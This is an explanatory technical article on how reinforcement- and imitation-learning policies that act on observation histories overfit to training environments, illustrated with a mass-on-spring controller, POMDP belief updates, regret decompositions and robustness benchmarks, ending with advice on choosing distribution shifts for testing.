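# Policies that act on observation histories: why they overfit, and how to choose and test a history encoder for a changed environment

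## Hidden state, observation histories and changed environments

A controller measures a system, chooses an action, and measures again. A thermostat reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off; the controller of a robot arm reads joint angles and camera images and sets motor torques. In machine learning, the rule that turns measurements into actions is called a policy. Two common ways to learn a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Imitation learning fits it to the recorded actions of a demonstrator, often a person steering the robot by remote control.

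Measurements of most physical systems are incomplete. Char and Schneider (2023), in *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks*, give the example of a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that holds plasma in a magnetic field for nuclear fusion. Sensors cannot measure the full condition of the plasma in real time, and the machine is so expensive to run that the policy has to learn in an imperfect simulator first. Past measurements can provide part of the missing information, but in training they also reflect quirks of the simulator, and a policy that relies on those quirks may perform badly on the real machine.

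### A mass on a spring

A much smaller system already has both problems. A spring and a damper (a device that resists motion in proportion to speed) connect a mass to a wall, and the controller pushes the mass with a force $F$. With $x$ for the distance from the resting position, the motion obeys

$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + kx = F,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $c$ the damping and $k$ the stiffness of the spring. Char and Schneider use this system as a test task: the policy has 100 time steps and at most 10 newtons of force to bring the mass to a target position. In the simplest version the mass is always 20, the spring constant 2 and the damping 4 (SI units, presumably).

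Suppose the only sensor measures position. A single reading of $x = 0.5$ could come from a mass moving quickly towards the target or away from it, and the two cases need opposite pushes. Two readings a time $\Delta$ apart give an estimate of velocity, $(x_t - x_{t-1})/\Delta$, but it can be a poor one. If each reading may be off by a millimetre and the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, the estimate may be off by 0.2 metres per second, so a longer run of readings still helps.

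Three position readings give an acceleration, which gives information about the mass if the controller also knows the force. Starting at rest, a push of 10 newtons accelerates a 20 kg mass at 0.5 m/s² and a 100 kg mass at 0.1 m/s². With $F = 0$, multiplying $m$, $c$ and $k$ by the same number leaves the equation unchanged, so the controller can learn the ratios between the three constants by watching the mass swing freely, but not the mass itself. This is why a useful record often includes past actions as well as past measurements.

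### The formal model

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has sets of states $S$, actions $A$ and observations $\Omega$. At each step, the system is in some state $s$ and the policy chooses an action $a$. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$ and yields a reward $R(s,a)$, and the policy receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(s',a,o)$. The aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

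The word "Markov" refers to the states. Given the present state and action, earlier states add nothing to a prediction of the next one. For the spring with known constants, position and velocity together form such a state. Chen's *State Space Intro*, lecture slides on linear systems, describes the state as the memory a system keeps of its past inputs. A policy that receives only position is missing part of that memory. Observations do not have the Markov property, because the previous position reading helps to predict the next one even when the current reading is known. The two readings together indicate the velocity.

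The mass, the stiffness and the damping are system parameters: constants that the policy does not observe and that may differ from one episode to the next. One can treat them as further components of the hidden state that happen never to change within an episode. The research literature often gives this case a name of its own, meta-reinforcement learning, but as François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the policy faces the same need in both cases. It can do better by taking into account the whole history

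$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, r_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t),$$

that is, everything it has observed, done and received as reward so far.

### Belief states and sufficient statistics

What should a policy extract from the history? In principle, the belief state: the probability of each hidden state given the history, $b_t(s) = P(s \mid h_t)$. Nobody has to recompute it from the beginning at every step, since Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$, the action $a$ and the new observation $o$ into the new belief

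$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum uses the dynamics to project the old belief forward, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares, with a goal on the third. The other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. If an agent starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs should become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they should be 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now probably in square 4, even though each observation ruled out only the goal square.

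However, exact inference gives the correct beliefs only if $T$ matches the environment. If the floor becomes slippery and moves succeed only half the time, the correct beliefs after the same two moves are 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. An agent still using the old $T$ would be fairly confident that it was on the fourth square, although the probability of that is now one in six.

Within a fixed model the belief state is a sufficient statistic, a summary that gives the same probabilities over hidden states as the whole history. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, write the condition for a summary $\phi(h)$ as

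$$P(s \mid h) = P(s \mid \phi(h)) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

They also define an approximate version, in which the two distributions may differ by a total of at most $\epsilon$, and bound how much this difference can reduce the return. A sufficient statistic doesn't have to be a list of probabilities. For the spring, position and velocity are sufficient if the readings are noiseless and the constants are known.

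### From history to a fixed-size summary

An obvious alternative would be to skip the summary, list every possible history and learn the best action for each. The count rules this out. Suppose the position sensor distinguishes only 10 values and the controller only 3 levels of force, and leave rewards aside. There are 10 possible histories at the first reading, and every further step multiplies the number by $3 \times 10 = 30$:

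$$|\Omega|\,(|A|\,|\Omega|)^{n} = 10 \times 30^{n}$$

after $n$ steps. That makes 300 after one step, about $6 \times 10^{15}$ after ten and more than $10^{148}$ after a hundred. Physics excludes most of these, since a heavy mass cannot jump across its range in one step. But even if each reading left only two possible continuations, a hundred steps would give about $10^{30}$ histories, and no training run visits more than a vanishing share of them. The number of possible policies grows faster still. A policy that reacts to the current reading alone is one of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, deterministic rules; let it take in one earlier reading and action as well, and there are $3^{300}$, roughly $10^{143}$.

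Computing the belief state instead requires $T$ and $O$, which a learning algorithm often does not have, and *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a second reason why deep reinforcement learning mostly avoids it: that paper calls the exact computation too expensive in practice. The usual substitute is a history encoder, a function $\phi$ that turns the history into a vector $z_t$ of fixed size. In the notation of Char and Schneider,

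$$z_t = \phi(o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, r_{1:t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_t, z_t),$$

where $o_{1:t}$ stands for all observations up to step $t$. Some encoders leave out the actions or the rewards. Since $z_t$ already depends on the current observation, passing $o_t$ to the policy a second time looks redundant, but Char and Schneider found it essential for good performance. The encoder is usually a neural network, recurrent or otherwise, and it trains together with the policy.

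Systems that do maintain a belief can have the same structure. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) approximates the belief with a set of sampled states, moves them through the transition model, reweights them by each new observation, and compresses the set into a vector. The policy receives this vector along with the observed part of the state. Bayes' rule determines what the set represents, but a learned $z_t$ need not represent a belief about anything. It will hold whatever helped to raise the reward, or to predict the demonstrator's action, during training.

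The information $z_t$ should hold varies greatly between tasks. For the spring, the last few readings are nearly enough. In a toy task from *Workspace Models* (2026), an agent starts at 0 and must end at either +1 or −1, and it is told which only once, at a random moment. $z_t$ must then retain that target for an arbitrarily long time, and an encoder that receives only the last two observations will usually have lost it.

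### Three ways to lose return

A policy that acts on $(o_t, z_t)$ can fall short of the best possible return because the summary $z_t$ omits something the task requires. If the spring controller sees only position, or if its $z_t$ fails to capture velocity, it cannot learn to brake at the right moment, however much training data it has. François-Lavet and colleagues call this loss asymptotic bias because it remains even with unlimited data.

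Limited data cause a separate loss, overfitting in the narrow sense. The 2018 textbook illustrates it with a three-by-three grid. Leaving the grid on the left always gives a reward of 0.6. On the right, each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.25 and gives a reward of 1 if it does. Going left is better on average, since it yields 0.6 every three steps, compared with 1 every six. Suppose the learner has one recorded attempt for each square and action. The chance that at least one of the three attempts on the right succeeded is $1 - 0.75^3$, about 58 per cent. In that case, a learner that treats recorded outcomes as certain will estimate that it can always get the larger reward. It will also treat the row as relevant, although the row has no effect.

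Writing $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy, $\pi_D$ for the policy learned from a dataset $D$, $\pi_\infty$ for the one the same method would learn from unlimited data, and $V$ for expected return, the two losses add up:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_D} = \underbrace{(V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_\infty})}_{\text{omitted information}} + \underbrace{(V^{\pi_\infty} - V^{\pi_D})}_{\text{limited data}}.$$

(Strictly, the second term is an average over the datasets one might have drawn.) Every $V$ in this equation refers to the environment that produced the data. The equation therefore omits a third loss, the loss from relying on facts that hold only in the training environment.

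The spring shows how that third loss can arise even with unlimited data and a sufficient summary. Suppose training uses only a 20 kg mass, and two encoders both output the velocity. One takes differences of position. The other ignores later positions and calculates the velocity from the starting conditions and the forces applied since, using the equation of motion with $m = 20$. The two outputs are identical in training, so both encoders lead to the same reward. With a 100 kg mass on the spring, the second encoder outputs five times the true speed in the first moments of a push from rest. Differencing still gives the right velocity, but the summary is no longer sufficient, because the best push now depends on the mass, which the policy didn't need to know in training. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the environment, so a change of environment can make it insufficient.

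Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, give a clear example of this loss. An agent has to cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle, which can be in one of three places. The agent observes only whether the obstacle is in its current row, not its own position. They computed a controller for each layout directly from the model, so there was no sampling error. Each controller did well in its own layout but hit the obstacle at least once, on average, in at least one of the others. They call this overfitting, and much of the literature uses the same word for both losses. This is unfortunate because more data from the same environment fixes only the loss caused by limited data.

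The same example gives reason to doubt that memory itself is the problem. A controller with just two memory states, optimised against all three layouts, kept the probability of a collision to at most 2 per cent in each by using its memory to identify the layout.

### Environment shift and history shift

The obstacle that moves and the mass that grows are examples of environment shift, in which the dynamics, sensing or system parameters differ between training and test. Galesloot and colleagues formalise it as a set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. The real environment is one of these POMDPs, but which one is not known in advance. They score a policy by its return in the POMDP where it performs worst, and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same definition.

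A policy can also meet unfamiliar histories in an unchanged environment. Suppose a skilled operator demonstrates the spring task and always brings the mass smoothly to the target. A policy trained on these recordings makes a small error and overshoots. The mass, spring and sensor are the same, but no recording contains an overshoot, so the encoder receives a history unlike any in its training data. The policy's next output may then make the error worse. This is history shift, a difference between the histories in the data and those the policy itself produces. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put two spoonfuls of sugar into a coffee and misses a few times. The misses do not change the amount of sugar in the cup, but they produce a history that the demonstrations do not cover.

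Environment shift nearly always causes some history shift, since a heavier object moves along different paths, but history shift can also occur without environment shift. The two need different remedies. Reinforcement learning that keeps collecting episodes with its current policy trains on roughly the histories that this policy generates, which limits history shift but does not correct a simulator with the wrong mass. Learning from a fixed dataset does not limit history shift in this way. The analysis by François-Lavet and colleagues assumes that whoever collected the data had some chance of taking every action after every history. Expert demonstrations usually violate that assumption, because a good operator seldom makes the mistakes from which the policy will have to recover.

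Under these conditions, an encoder should be both flexible and robust. It is flexible to the extent that it can represent many functions of the history, so that training can find the summary a given task needs. It is robust to the extent that a policy using it keeps its return when the environment or the histories differ from those in training.

The two can conflict. An encoder that outputs only the difference between the last two positions cannot learn to compute velocity from a memorized mass of 20 kg, so it avoids that error, but its output also cannot indicate to the policy that the mass is now 100 kg.

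## How a policy comes to depend on patterns that hold only in training

Take away the spring and the damper, so that only the controller's force moves the mass. The mass is 20 kg and starts at rest, and the task is to bring it to 0.5 m/s and hold that speed. The controller pushes with 10 newtons for one second and then lets the mass coast. Without a spring, the two encoders compared earlier, one differencing positions and one relying on the training mass, reduce to two short formulas:

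$$\hat v_{\text{diff}} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta}, \qquad \hat v_{\text{force}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i<t} F_i\,\Delta .$$

With a time step $\Delta$ of 0.1 s, the coasting mass moves 5 cm between readings, so differencing gives 0.5 m/s. The force sum adds ten pushes of 10 N × 0.1 s and divides the total by 20 kg, which is also 0.5 m/s. The two agree after any other sequence of pushes too. (While the force is on, differencing lags by half a time step, but a formula with three readings largely corrects for that.)

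If a 40 kg mass replaces it, the same push produces a speed of 0.25 m/s. Differencing gives the correct speed because the mass now moves 2.5 cm between readings. The force sum still gives 0.5 m/s because the number 20 is fixed in the network's weights. A policy that uses differencing keeps pushing for another second and reaches the right speed, while one that uses the force sum stops pushing and lets the mass coast at half that speed indefinitely.

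As with the spring, the training reward cannot choose between encoders that give the same output on every history that occurs in training, and more episodes with the 20 kg mass do not help. Nor are there only two candidates, because any weighted average

$$\alpha\,\hat v_{\text{diff}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat v_{\text{force}}$$

is also correct in training, and at 40 kg it gives $0.5 - 0.25\alpha$. What sets $\alpha$ is everything other than the reward, such as the network's design, its initial weights and the optimiser.

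Which feature counts as spurious depends on the task and on what changes. If the task were to stop the moving mass, the force sum would be more useful, because the push needed to stop the mass equals the push that set it moving, however heavy it is. A new sensor that reports centimetres instead of metres would make differencing give wrong values but would not affect the force sum.

### The robust feature has a price

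The two estimates are exactly tied only if the position sensor is perfect. Suppose each reading has an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The error in the difference of two readings then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and dividing by 0.1 seconds to get velocity makes it about $14s$ per second. A sensor that is typically off by 1 cm therefore gives a velocity that is off by about 0.14 m/s, more than a quarter of the speed in the example. The force sum does not use the position sensor, so it has none of this error.

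With a noisy sensor, then, training favours the force sum, which is the more fragile of the two estimates. Real motors do not deliver exactly the commanded force, so the best estimate in training would usually mix the two. At 40 kg the force sum is wrong by 0.25 m/s, and differencing is more accurate only if $s$ is below about 1.8 cm. Taking the difference over ten steps instead of one cuts the noise to $1.4s$ per second, but it gives the average speed over the past second, which lags whenever the speed changes.

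### Observational overfitting

The best-known early study of this mechanism, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), trained image-based policies on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. Reward in the game grows with the distance travelled to the right. Maps of which pixels influenced the policy highlighted the score and timer in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures, all of which change steadily as the character advances. A policy that received only the scoreboard still trained to a reward of 5,000, the level at which training stopped for the ordinary policies. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, while leaving the clouds visible, produced a small but real gain in test reward, from 1052 to 1141 for one network and from 1130 to 1250 for another, with a standard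 deviation of 40 between runs.

Their model of the problem splits each observation into a part $f(s)$ that depends on the state in the same way in every level and a part $g_\theta(s)$ whose dependence on the state changes with the level $\theta$. The simplest version uses a linear system with a quadratic cost, for which the best action is a fixed matrix times the state, $a = Ps$. The policy does not receive $s$. It receives two vectors, $o_c = W_c s$, which is as long as $s$, and $o_\theta = W_\theta s$, which is much longer. $W_c$ is the same in all levels and $W_\theta$ is random for each. Both matrices preserve all the information in $s$, and multiplying by the transpose recovers it. In a single training level, every policy of the form

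$$a = \alpha\,P W_c^\top o_c + (1-\alpha)\,P W_\theta^\top o_\theta$$

therefore takes the optimal action $Ps$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. In a new level the first term is still correct and the second multiplies a scrambled state. This is the mixture of differencing and force sum again, with a thousand irrelevant dimensions by default instead of one.

The experiments also show that $\alpha$ is set by the path training takes through the available policies. For a one-step version, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random initial weights cannot remove the level-specific term, so some loss on new levels is certain. In the full version, the loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. Adding linear layers reduced the loss, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single layer can. The extra layers changed neither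 the reward nor the set of available policies, so the improvement must come from the path training takes.

None of this work involved memory. Each synthetic observation contained the full state, and Song and colleagues left recurrent policies to future work. The algebra plausibly carries over, since a history of readings and forces is also a long vector generated from a small state. A recurrent encoder may even be worse off in one respect, because it can count steps and so construct a timer when the screen shows none.

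Policies that act on a single image still have this problem on current robots. In an experiment from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, most horizontal pulls took place against a white background. When tested with that background, the policy often pulled horizontally when it should not have, and it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

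### Too little information or too much

When a policy fails in this way, either the encoder or the part that chooses actions may be at fault. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. Write $V(\rho, \pi)$ for the return of encoder $\rho$ with decision rule $\pi$. The regret of a trained pair $(\rho_0, \pi_0)$, meaning its distance from the best possible return, is the sum of

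$$R^{\text{rec}} = \max_{\rho,\pi} V(\rho,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi), \qquad R^{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi) - V(\rho_0,\pi_0).$$

Recognition regret is the return lost because of the encoder, even with the best decision rule on top of it. Decision regret is the further return lost because the actual decision rule is worse than the best one. In a changed environment, decision regret is the return recovered by retraining only the decision rule there, while keeping the encoder learned in training fixed. Recognition regret is the further return gained by retraining the encoder as well.

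They call a representation under-specific if most of the loss is recognition regret, because the encoder has kept a spurious cue and dropped what matters. They call it over-specific if most of the loss is decision regret, because the encoder has kept irrelevant details along with what matters, and the decision rule treats equivalent situations as different when those details differ.

The first experiment used a small maze in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door. In training, the door's colour revealed its position (red for north, green for centre, blue for south), but in testing the door was always grey. The second used a deterministic version of the Atari game Pong with a frame counter on the screen and decorative images beside the field. Hiding parts of the image could force the encoder towards either failure. Returns are scaled so that the largest possible loss is 1.

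| Task and what the agent could see | Regret in training | Loss in the test | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, everything | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Maze, door position hidden | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Pong, frame counter only, new starting states | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |
| Pong, counter hidden, new decorations | 0.001 | 0.642 | 0.001 | 0.641 |

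Training regret is close to zero in every row, so it would not have revealed the problem. For the agent that saw the whole maze, the division between recognition and decision regret is uncertain, with a spread of almost 0.4 on each part. A smaller $z$ is the obvious remedy for over-specific representations. Reducing that agent's encoder output from 64 channels lowered decision regret, but the encoder then kept information about the colour and lost information about the door, so recognition regret rose and the total did not improve.

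The maze agent had no memory and acted on a single 7-by-7 image. The Pong agent received a short history of the last four frames, but the counter was visible in each frame, so neither agent's spurious cue was a pattern across time.

The division between decision regret and recognition regret depends on the test as well as the encoder, as the moving mass shows. If every test episode uses a 40 kg mass, a retrained decision rule can halve the force sum, so the entire loss counts as decision regret. If the mass varies between test episodes, no fixed correction works, and much of the loss becomes recognition regret even though the encoder is the same.

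### Errors in the simulator

The training mass of 20 kg is specific to one environment. A simulator adds other regularities that hold nowhere else, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them because doing so raises the reward. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a policy for a robotic fish that commanded a rapid oscillation, which the simple fluid model did not penalise but the real motor does not reproduce. The researchers never ran this unconstrained policy on the fish, so how badly it would have performed there is unknown.

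*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared how policies for a four-legged robot performed in learned simulators and in a physics engine. The simulators were neural networks fitted to 10,000 recorded steps of walking without a fall, and they were accurate on held-out recordings. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes in the physics engine. In simulation, the states and commands of these policies lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original authors' policy.

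Both cases concern the policy as a whole and don't isolate what its encoder had learned. But they show that a policy can be accurate on recorded data and still fail completely in use, because training leads it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

### Memorised action sequences

If an environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, a policy doesn't need to observe anything, because the number of steps taken so far determines the state. A step counter is then a sufficient statistic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses the Brute, an algorithm that exploited this in Atari games by memorising successful action sequences and ignoring the screen. Agents of this kind had reached state-of-the-art scores. The paper proposes "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action with some probability, so that a fixed sequence soon goes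 out of step. The Pong agent that saw only the counter is a clearer demonstration, since it lost just 0.023 in training and nearly everything from new starting states.

Full determinism is not necessary if the policy nearly always passes through the same states at the same times, as a good policy tends to do in an environment with little noise.

### Habits that the policy creates for itself

In the examples so far, the misleading pattern was in the environment from the beginning, but a policy can also produce one. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent in a maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only once, so an adequate summary of the history has to contain both the signal and the current location.

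Early in training, when the agent wanders, the encoder needs to remember the initial signal. As the policy improves, the agent settles on going up after a green signal and down after a purple one, so its location alone reveals which signal it saw. The encoder can then drop the signal without any loss of reward. Suau and colleagues tested this by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip between the upper and lower paths. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal reliably, and the average return over ten trials dropped. The ice changes the dynamics, but it only pushes the agent onto paths that were also possible in the original maze, so the policy fails because of history shift.

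Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, tested the explanation more directly by flipping the remembered signal in the policy's input and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. In one group of agents, after 100,000 training steps, the signal had almost no effect except at the starting square. The imbalance in the data builds up quickly in a second task, where an agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. The agent observes its location and whether it holds the key, so it needs no memory. Even when it moves at random, it holds the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits to the door. When it picks the best action 90 per cent of the time, the figure is 99.9 per cent, so training contains hardly any examples of what happens at the door without the key.

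How strongly this shapes the policy depends on a detail of the learning rule. One can weight each update by the expected return of the action, its Q-value, or by its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the situation as the encoder represents it. If the encoder represents only the location, then

$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\bigr),$$

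where $\Phi(s)$ is the representation, $P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is how often this state and action occur among all those with the same representation, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the others. Common cases get small weights. For a step towards the door, the Q-value is always 1 with the key and 0 without it. The corresponding advantages are 0.305 and −0.695 for the random policy, and 0.006 and −0.994 for the 90 per cent policy. The rare failure then counts far more than the routine success.

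In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well both in training and when forced off their usual paths. Agents trained on Q-values did well only in training. But rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most implementations of the popular algorithm PPO do, removed the benefit. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in two of the tasks and made little difference in the maze with the remembered signal. Suau designed none of this to represent a realistic robot, and draws no conclusion about larger problems. The result that seems likely to carry over is that an encoder can lose information it once had, as a side effect of the policy getting better. (Imitation learning has a relative of this problem, in which the policy copies the demonstrator's past actions.)

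### Memory values that training never produced

A recurrent encoder can fail even if it has learned no particular false cue. Its output depends on a memory vector that it updates at each step, and training covers only the memory values that arise in training episodes. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied this in language models in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. In a Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the memory values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Models like this made worse predictions beyond the training length, and their outputs depended too heavily on the very first tokens.

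The models were repaired by starting some training sequences from the final memory of an unrelated sequence instead of from zero. After 500 such steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences could handle 128,000 tokens. A repaired model worked well with even larger memory values, so their size alone had not caused the failure. This is good evidence that the problem was training on too narrow a range of memory values. The evidence comes from text, though, where the input at position 8,000 looks much like the input at position 80. A robot whose memory has drifted also acts differently, which changes its next observations.

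Wang, He and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for control in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They built ten simple games, each with one version that shows the full state and one that hides part of it, and trained policies with seven kinds of memory. In the fully visible version the past is irrelevant, so past images should have no effect on the policy's value estimates. They measured this effect using the gradient of the estimate with respect to each past image. In every game and with every kind of memory, images from the first two thirds of the episode had a significant effect, even though the networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory.

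This does no visible harm in training, because the irrelevant past always looks roughly the same. Wang and colleagues then added noise to a single past image and found that the noise could change the policy's preferred action long afterwards. Shuffling the first few images of an episode had a similar effect, although each image on its own was ordinary. One of the shuffling tests used a transformer, which processes past inputs directly and has no recurrent memory, so drifting memory values cannot be the whole explanation.

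*MOON* (2026) studies robot navigation policies that follow spoken-style route instructions from camera images, and finds that their stored images become harmful once the robot has left the route. Replacing the stored images with an equally long series of copies of the current image, or of plain noise, left most of the harm in place. In this case, the harm seems to come less from misleading patterns in the old images than from how the policy responds to a long history.

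### Why a policy may need memory in order to generalise

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) make the main argument against giving the policy as little history as possible. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, they claim that training in a limited set of environments makes a problem partially observable even if the sensors show everything.

Their illustration is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map at the entrance, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is optimal there. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that strategy was inferior in every training zoo. The new map shows where the otters are, but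 their location is still hidden from the robot because it doesn't know how to read that map.

The formal version starts from a probability distribution over environments, given the training data. At the start of each test episode, one environment is drawn from this distribution and stays fixed, but the policy does not observe which one. This is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the distribution is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. As in other POMDPs, the best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment it is in. The best policy without memory may have to randomize its actions.

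A guessing game makes the difference measurable. The policy sees a picture, guesses its label, and loses one point for each wrong guess until it is right. Suppose that, after training, the labels "shirt", "coat" and "dress" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a new picture. A policy that always gives the most likely label is right on its first guess half the time and otherwise repeats "shirt" forever. A policy that remembers its wrong guesses and tries the labels in order of probability makes $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$ wrong guesses on average. The best policy without memory picks labels at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and makes about 1.9. Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with pictures of clothing. A standard algorithm learned to repeat the same guess and did worse on new pictures than variants that guessed at random after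 an error or worked by elimination, although all of them performed equally well in training.

Their larger experiment supports only one part of the argument, that accounting for uncertainty about the environment helps. They trained four policies on overlapping subsets of 200 levels of a video game, with a penalty for differing from one another, and combined them into one. On new levels, the combined policy did better than standard training in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, standard training produced a policy that did worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from. The experiment does not show that a learned memory would have helped more, and the derivation of the method assumes policies without memory.

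The equivalence also holds only if the distribution over environments is right. For the moving mass, if the distribution gives 40 kg no probability, the epistemic POMDP contains only 20 kg masses, and the force sum is a good estimate. Galesloot and colleagues avoid probabilities by optimising for the worst environment in a set, but the set must still include the environment the policy will face.

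If heavier masses are possible, the force sum becomes useful again. After one second of pushing, the forces add up to 10 newton-seconds and differencing gives 0.25 m/s, so dividing the first by the second gives a mass of 40 kg. An encoder needs to keep both quantities to identify the mass this way, so discarding the forces as a precaution removes that ability. When training uses a single mass, the ratio is always 20 and computing it doesn't increase the reward. Training encourages the policy to learn the comparison only if the mass varies.

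## Setting up a test of robustness

The differencing encoder and the force sum get the same return on the 20 kg mass, so only a run in a different environment can distinguish them. Before choosing that environment, it is worth checking that the task needs a history encoder.

### Does the task need memory?

To check whether a task can benefit from a history encoder, one can train three policies with the same learning algorithm, network size and number of steps. The first receives only the current observation, the second uses the history encoder, and the third receives the full state. For the spring with a position sensor, the first receives the current position, the second receives the sequence of past positions and forces, and the third receives the position and velocity. If the first policy does as well as the third, the encoder has no room to improve performance, and the task cannot be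 used to rank encoders.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task memory-improvable if policies with more information about the state perform better than policies with less, with other factors roughly equal. The policy without memory sets the floor and the better-informed one sets the ceiling. In the board game Battleship, the full state includes the positions of the ships, which no memory of past shots could reveal completely. A policy that sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses is therefore a fairer ceiling than one that sees the full state.

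Some popular tasks fail this check. In several simulated robot tasks that hide positions or velocities, recurrent policies outperformed memoryless policies that received the full state. Past observations cannot contain more useful information than the full state, so the advantage must come from something else, such as the way a recurrent network learns. In two other tasks, which add noise to the sensors, memoryless policies already do well. Tao and colleagues also found that wider networks raised the return on a walking task, and that running 256 copies of a maze in parallel instead of 64 generally helped, even with the same total number of steps. So a new encoder that comes with a larger network may look better for reasons unrelated to memory.

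Tao and colleagues trained three kinds of memory policy on their own suite, with 30 random seeds each. All three scored between the floor and the ceiling, which makes the suite suitable for comparing encoders. However, training and testing use the same environment, so the suite measures how well a policy remembers, not how well it transfers.

A transfer test should check in both environments whether memory helps, because memory that adds nothing while the mass is fixed can still help once the mass varies.

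### Choosing the shift

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by where they enter the control loop. Dynamics shifts change how the system responds, observation shifts corrupt the readings, and action shifts alter the command on its way to the motor. Rewards and the delays between sensing and acting can also change. Semantic shifts include changes such as different lighting or a goal in a new place.

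An encoder can be robust to one kind of shift and fragile to another. A heavier mass causes errors in the force sum but not in differencing, while a noisier position sensor does the reverse. A delay between command and motor can cause errors in an encoder that compares force with acceleration, because it pairs each force with the wrong acceleration. The test should therefore include the shift the designer expects in use, preferably at a measured size. Chen and colleagues grade most shifts in four levels. For three simulated walking and hopping robots, gravity, body dimensions and motor strength depart from normal by 10 per cent at the first level and 40 per cent at the fourth. For a two-armed robot, they took the delay of 83 milliseconds from hardware logs, which placed it at the second level of their scale.

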